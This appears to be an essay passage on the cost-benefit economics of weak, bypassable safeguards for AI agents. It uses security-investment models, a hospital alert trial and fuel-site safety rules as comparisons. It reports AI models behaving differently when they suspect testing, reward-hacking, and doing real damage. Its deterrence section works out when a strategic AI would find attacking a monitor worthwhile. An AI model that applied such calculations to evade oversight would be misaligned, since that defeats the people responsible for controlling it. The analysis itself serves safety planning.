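Owners who can't rely on a clean record in ordinary use may turn to tests that tempt the model to misbehave. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested, because it may behave differently when it thinks the situation is real.

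A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse as well as better. In Anthropic's July incidents, the models did real damage partly because they mistook real companies for simulated ones. A model that believes it is in an ethics test has a reason to be careful, but one that believes it is in a hacking exercise may see no harm in attacking whatever it finds. So an owner can't correct for suspicion just by assuming that real behavior will be somewhat worse than test behavior.

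Testing can also fail for other reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as its investigation later found. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but says the most worrying behavior is still difficult to find before release.

A model's uncertainty about whether it is being tested can also help the owner. A strategic system that can't tell tests from real opportunities to misbehave has to treat every opportunity as a possible test, so its good conduct extends to real use, but only until it learns to tell the difference.

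### What deterrence assumes

A barrier that a strategic system could get past may still discourage it from trying. Suppose the system compares an attempt with carrying on as it is, and that it would gain G if it succeeded and lose L if people caught it. An attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success, by its own estimate, is high enough:

**chance of success > L ÷ (G + L)**

If G is 10 and L is 90, to use invented values, the system needs to be more than 90 percent sure of success before it acts. A filter that it could always get past would still deter it if the filter had a 20 percent chance of raising an alarm in time to stop it. This is probably the best case for using a bypassable safeguard against a strategic system, since the safeguard can deter the system without being able to block it.

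The result depends on what the system wants, which the owner doesn't know. A system that valued its aim at 9,000 and would lose the same 90 if caught would try whenever its chance of success was above 1 percent, unless it expected better odds later. Deterrence works best on systems with modest aims, which are not the systems people fear most.

The system must also have something to lose. If it expects the developer to replace it next month, it loses very little by getting caught. If L falls from 90 to 5, the chance it needs before acting falls from 90 percent to 33 percent. A developer who retires models often may therefore give a strategic system a reason to act early. But a system that cares about what its copies do has more to lose, because the developer may retrain all of them after catching one.

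The threat of shutdown also wouldn't deter a system that has no goals beyond its current task. The model Anthropic trained on flawed environments seems to have been like this, as it showed no sign of self-preservation or of seeking reward beyond the task. Only a penalty it expected to affect its current score would be likely to deter it. But such a system also has no reason to behave well for months to prepare for a later opportunity. It would probably cross a limit as soon as that looked like the best way to score, perhaps while it was still weak enough for an ordinary alarm to catch it.

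## Costs, benefits and when a weak control is worth having

An owner deciding whether to add a weak safeguard can put its savings and its costs into one sum, with every term in dollars a year:

**net benefit = accidents prevented + deliberate harm blocked + harm limited by earlier detection − building and review − false stops − harm from added exposure**

A false stop is a block on something harmless that the agent needed to do.

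### The account for one company

In the example of the company whose agents carry out 100,000 tasks a year, again with invented figures, careless crossings cost $1 million a year. The company also faces a small chance of a deliberate failure, in which an agent with a hidden aim does great damage. The expected cost of that failure is another $1 million a year, which could mean a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $100 million.

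The company is considering a clear rule and a filter that enforces it. Together they would prevent 70 percent of the losses from carelessness. They would cut the expected cost of a deliberate failure by only 15 percent, 5 percent from blocking and 10 percent from earlier detection.

| Item | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Accidents prevented | +700,000 |
| Deliberate harm blocked | +50,000 |
| Harm limited by earlier detection | +100,000 |
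| Building and review | −50,000 |
| False stops | −20,000 |
| Net gain before any added exposure | +780,000 |

More than four fifths of the savings come from preventing accidents. The company would still gain $630,000 a year if the safeguard did nothing against a misaligned agent, so it can buy the safeguard without settling how likely misalignment is.

Losses of $1.15 million remain, of which $850,000 come from the possible deliberate failure. If the company uses its agents more because it feels safer, these losses grow too, and an increase of about 68 percent cancels the gain. The earlier break-even formula gives a limit of 74 percent because it leaves out the safeguard's cost.

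This can happen even if the number of tasks stays the same. Suppose the company gives its agents access to the payroll system, which doubles the expected cost of a deliberate failure but doesn't change the losses from carelessness. That adds $850,000 in expected costs and turns the gain into a loss of $70,000.

### How a larger possible disaster changes the answer

People will dispute the $1 million figure for a deliberate failure more than any other, so the next table varies it. The last column assumes the safeguard does nothing about deliberate failures.

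| Expected yearly cost of a deliberate failure | Net gain with no added exposure | Added exposure that cancels the gain | The same, if the safeguard stops only accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $630,000 | 210% | 210% |
| $1 million | $780,000 | 68% | 48% |
| $10 million | $2.1 million | 24% | 6% |
| $100 million | $15.6 million | 18% | 0.6% |

If exposure stays the same, a larger possible disaster makes the safeguard more valuable, because it removes 15 percent of a larger expected cost. But the other 85 percent remains, so a smaller increase in use is enough to cancel the gain. If the company expands its use by half, the safeguard is worth having only if the expected cost of a deliberate failure is below about $1.7 million. With a 20 percent expansion, the limit is about $28.5 million.

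People worried about wiped folders and people worried about catastrophe can therefore agree on installing the filter. They will disagree about what the company may do next, and those worried about catastrophe have good reason to object if anyone uses the filter to justify giving agents more access.

### What the extra use is worth

Companies run agents because the work is valuable, so wider use has benefits as well as the dangers considered so far. The safeguard cuts expected losses from $20 to $11.50 a task. A task that earns the company $15 after ordinary running costs would therefore lose $5 on average without the safeguard and make $3.50 with it.

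If the company then adds 68,000 such tasks, it earns about $1 million more and adds about $780,000 in expected losses. The added losses cancel the entire safety gain, but the company still comes out ahead. This is rational as long as the company pays for its own accidents.

Otherwise it can end up in the "dangerous valley" described earlier. Careless crossings account for only $3 of the $11.50. If other people would bear the other $8.50, from the possible deliberate failure, the company gains by automating a task worth $4, even though the total cost to everyone is $11.50.

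Figures from Anthropic's automatic filter give some idea of how these terms compare. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced a single approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while the filter blocked 89 percent of the same commands. With the filter, 11 percent got through instead of 86 percent, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to get the same number through.

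Use has grown as well. Business customers who adopted the filter submit about 25 percent more proposed code changes, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. The 25 percent increase is far below the eightfold break-even. The ninefold increase is slightly above it, but longer stretches without an interruption don't necessarily mean a proportional increase in risky work. The filter's real advantage could also be smaller, because the testers might have read the prompts more carefully if they had been working on their own code.

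### How much to spend

The best-known answer to how much a company should spend on security comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their model, v is the probability that an attack succeeds without any further spending, and L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anybody attacks. If the company spends z dollars more, the probability of success falls to S(z, v), and

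**net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z**

Each dollar spent on protection reduces the expected loss by less than the dollar before it, so the company should stop when the next dollar would save only a dollar. In one numerical example, an attack would certainly succeed if the company spent nothing, and the expected loss would be $400,000. Spending $100,000 halves the probability of success and so reduces the expected loss by $200,000. A second $100,000 would cut the probability to a third, reducing the expected loss by only about another $67,000. The company should therefore stop at $100,000, a quarter of the original expected loss.

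Gordon and Loeb studied two broad families of such curves and found that the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. (The number e is about 2.718.) The second family makes it easy to see why. There, every dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion, and if the first dollar saves x dollars,

**best spending ÷ expected loss = ln(x) ÷ x**

If the first dollar spent on protection saves only a dollar, the company should spend nothing. If it saves $100, spending about 5 percent of the expected loss removes nearly all the risk. The best amount to spend, as a share of the expected loss, peaks at 37 percent, when the first dollar saves about $2.72.

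The 100,000-task company has expected losses of $2 million, which puts its ceiling at about $736,000. Its safeguard costs a tenth of that. But a filter that costs less than the ceiling is still a waste of money if it stops nothing.

In the model's second family, a company should spend nothing to protect extremely vulnerable information, because each dollar makes so little difference. With one set of numbers, protection is worth the money only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10 and 70 percent. Similarly, if an agent can get past almost any filter, a better filter may be the wrong thing to buy, even though the danger is greatest in that case.

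Later work disagrees about how far the 37 percent limit extends. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) cites a 2012 proof by Baryshnikov that it holds far beyond the two original families. But the attacker in the original model doesn't react to the defense. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who also decides rationally how much to invest, and finds that a defender may do best by spending up to the entire potential loss. Small changes in the system's initial vulnerability can also switch the defender's best choice from heavy spending to none. The original model's attacker resembles a careless agent more than a strategic one, which is closer to the attacker who reacts.

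### Losses too large for the model

Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude catastrophes. The company in their model is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about averages, so it treats a certain loss of $1 million the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion. A real company that would go bankrupt after losing $1 billion has good reason to prefer the certain loss. Gordon and Loeb expect a more cautious company to spend more, but they leave the calculation out.

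Bankruptcy also distorts the calculation in the other direction. A company worth $200 million can't pay for more than $200 million of damage, so any damage beyond that doesn't add to its own expected loss, however many other people it could hurt. Taking 37 percent of an expected loss also gives little guidance when estimates of that loss differ a thousandfold.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from what people would pay to avoid dying. At the value of life Jones uses, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person in the United States. If the risk is spread over twenty years, spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations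 count for nothing.

Whether a bypassable safeguard is worth its cost depends crucially on how well it works. A large enough danger can justify an enormous budget without justifying any particular item in it. If a confirmation prompt has no effect on a system trying to kill people, the prompt is no more useful when more people are at risk.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States took two partial measures to prevent another such attack: it strengthened cockpit doors and put more armed air marshals on planes. Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, estimate that the doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved and the marshals $180 million. The usual limit for government safety rules is $1 million to $10 million. The doors cost $40 million a year and the marshals $900 million, which implies that the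 doors save about 50 lives a year and the marshals about 5.

These estimates depend heavily on judgment because hijackings of that kind are rare, but the gap is so wide that even large errors wouldn't close it. Passengers now expect to die in a hijacking, so they will fight back, and the doors keep out many of the hijackers passengers can't stop. Marshals therefore add little to these two safeguards, much as a third AI judge added little to two from the same company.

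### The price of a false stop

The company budgeted $20,000 a year for false stops. Anthropic reports that its filter wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions. At that error rate, a filter that checks 50 actions in each of the company's tasks would make 20,000 false stops a year, so the budget allows $1 for each.

That is realistic only if the agent can recover by itself. Anthropic's filter returns the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way, and the agent usually has to retry only once after a false stop. If an employee had to sort out each false stop at a cost of $50, false stops would cost $1 million and the company would lose $200,000 a year, even though the safeguard would catch just as much. The safeguard loses money if each false stop costs more than $40.

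A stricter filter also tends to block more harmless actions. Anthropic's filter has two stages. The first is fast and strict, and on its own it misses only 6.6 percent of real overeager actions but wrongly blocks 8.5 percent of harmless ones. The second stage rechecks whatever the first flags, which cuts the wrong blocks to 0.4 percent but raises the misses to the 17 percent mentioned earlier.

With the first stage alone, the company would have 405,000 more false stops a year and would catch about another tenth of the bad actions. At $1 a stop, this is worthwhile only if the bad actions would otherwise cost more than about $3.9 million a year. The company could sensibly use the strict setting for its customer database and the lenient one for everything else. Similarly, Anthropic's filter never approves sending code or secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to do that has to leave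 the automatic mode or run the command personally.

### A trial of near-hard stops in hospitals

Hospital software often warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and medical researchers have tested how hard these warnings should be to override. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* explains that with a soft stop, the doctor usually only has to acknowledge the warning to continue. A hard stop holds up the order, sometimes until the doctor takes a substantial step, such as calling a pharmacist. A hard stop that can be overridden this way is still a bypassable safeguard, but bypassing it takes more effort.

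Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomized trial, published by their team in 2010, of a nearly hard stop at two Philadelphia hospitals. This alert warned clinicians about combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take both. The team assigned 985 clinicians to the alert and 986 to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them.

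The alert blocked the order. A clinician could override it by calling the pharmacy or entering that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. A response counted as desired if the clinician didn't order the drug again within ten minutes. That happened after 57 percent of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5 percent of 148 occasions in the other group when an alert would have appeared. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

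Before the trial, the university's ethics board was so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether the other group should go without it. It allowed the trial on condition that somebody checked the results every month. After about six months, the board ended the trial early because those checks had found delays in treatment that it considered serious. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient never got it as a preventive. Two others went without warfarin for one and three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

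Compared with the phone calls, the alert produced roughly 85 additional desired responses and four delays. If every response counted equally, the alert would be worth having unless a delay did more than about 21 times as much harm as a prescription the alert prevented. But the 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, so about one patient in thirteen had a delay. The trial also didn't measure how many patients bled. Strom and Schinnar conclude that nobody can tell from the trial whether the alert did more good than harm.

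Part of the problem is that success was measured by compliance, so a doctor who gave up on a drug that the patient urgently needed was counted as giving the "desired" response. An owner who counts only how often agents obey a filter will make the same mistake. The owner should also count the legitimate tasks that agents abandon.

The trial isn't an argument for removing warnings. In a review of 69 studies, most of them of alerts that interrupt the prescriber, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* finds that almost all reported better prescribing. How hard to make the stop depends on the cost of both kinds of mistake. If p is the probability that an action is harmful, H the harm that a block prevents and C the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless action, a block pays when

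**p × H > (1 − p) × C**

If an agent is about to delete a folder, a wrong block might cost $1 and a wrong deletion $500, so the filter should block whenever the chance of harm is above 0.2 percent. For a critically ill patient, going without a drug may be as harmful as the drug interaction the block is meant to prevent. In that case, blocking the order is worthwhile only if the order is more likely wrong than right. If the pharmacist can override the block within a minute, a wrong block does less harm, so the hospital can block orders at a much lower chance of harm.

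### When a weak control earns its cost

The account also suggests that a company should first set a clear limit before it relies on a weak control. A clear limit prevents accidental crossings and makes the remaining ones more informative.

The limit must also be loose enough that few harmless agents cross it while doing their work. In the earlier example, a clear rule reduced the alarms at this company from 1,201 a year to 181. If a proper review costs $200, the rule cuts the yearly cost of review from about $240,000 to about $36,000. Only the lower cost fits within the $50,000 that the company set aside for building and review.

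Earlier detection saves the $100,000 only if the agent can't alter the record and a particular person is responsible for responding to it. If either condition isn't met, the company should count the saving as zero. Including it by mistake costs little in this example, but if the expected cost of a deliberate failure were $10 million, the company would be counting on $1 million of protection that doesn't exist.

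After a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed and exploded in 2005, British regulators and industry wrote strict rules for what a site may count as protection. Under *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a layer of protection counts only if it is effective, independent of the other layers, and open to continued checking. To be effective, it has to detect the danger, determine what to do, and act in time. An alarm with nobody assigned to respond to it therefore doesn't count, and neither does an employee who occasionally looks at the tanks. If the alarm runs through the site's ordinary control system, the operator's response can count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

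Companies find these rules hard to follow. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined seven safety studies that fuel sites submitted. Most used some data that were unsuitable or highly uncertain, and only one tested how much its result would change if an uncertain number were wrong. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, adds that companies tend to be optimistic about human reliability, and that the UK regulator refuses credit for an operator who has other demands on their time. By that standard, the owner of an AI agent could claim no credit for an employee who approves its requests alongside other work.

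Tests can also determine how much credit an AI safeguard gets. By the calculation used earlier for 500 failed attempts, a safeguard must stop 29 independent, realistic attempts in a row to get credit for a tenfold reduction, and 299 for a hundredfold reduction. A filter that has stopped 299 careless deletions gets no credit against an agent that is trying to deceive it.

Nobody has a good sample of strategic crossings to test the safeguards on, so for now the justified estimate of how much they reduce such crossings may be close to zero. The company should still install the rule and the filter, which gain it $630,000 a year from preventing accidents alone. But it should decide how much access to give its agents as if these safeguards did not reduce the $1 million expected loss from a deliberate failure. It should judge the plan to isolate the payroll data the same way. If isolation would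 remove that whole loss, it would still be worth $850,000 a year even if the filter prevented 15 percent of the loss, so the filter is a poor reason to cancel the plan.
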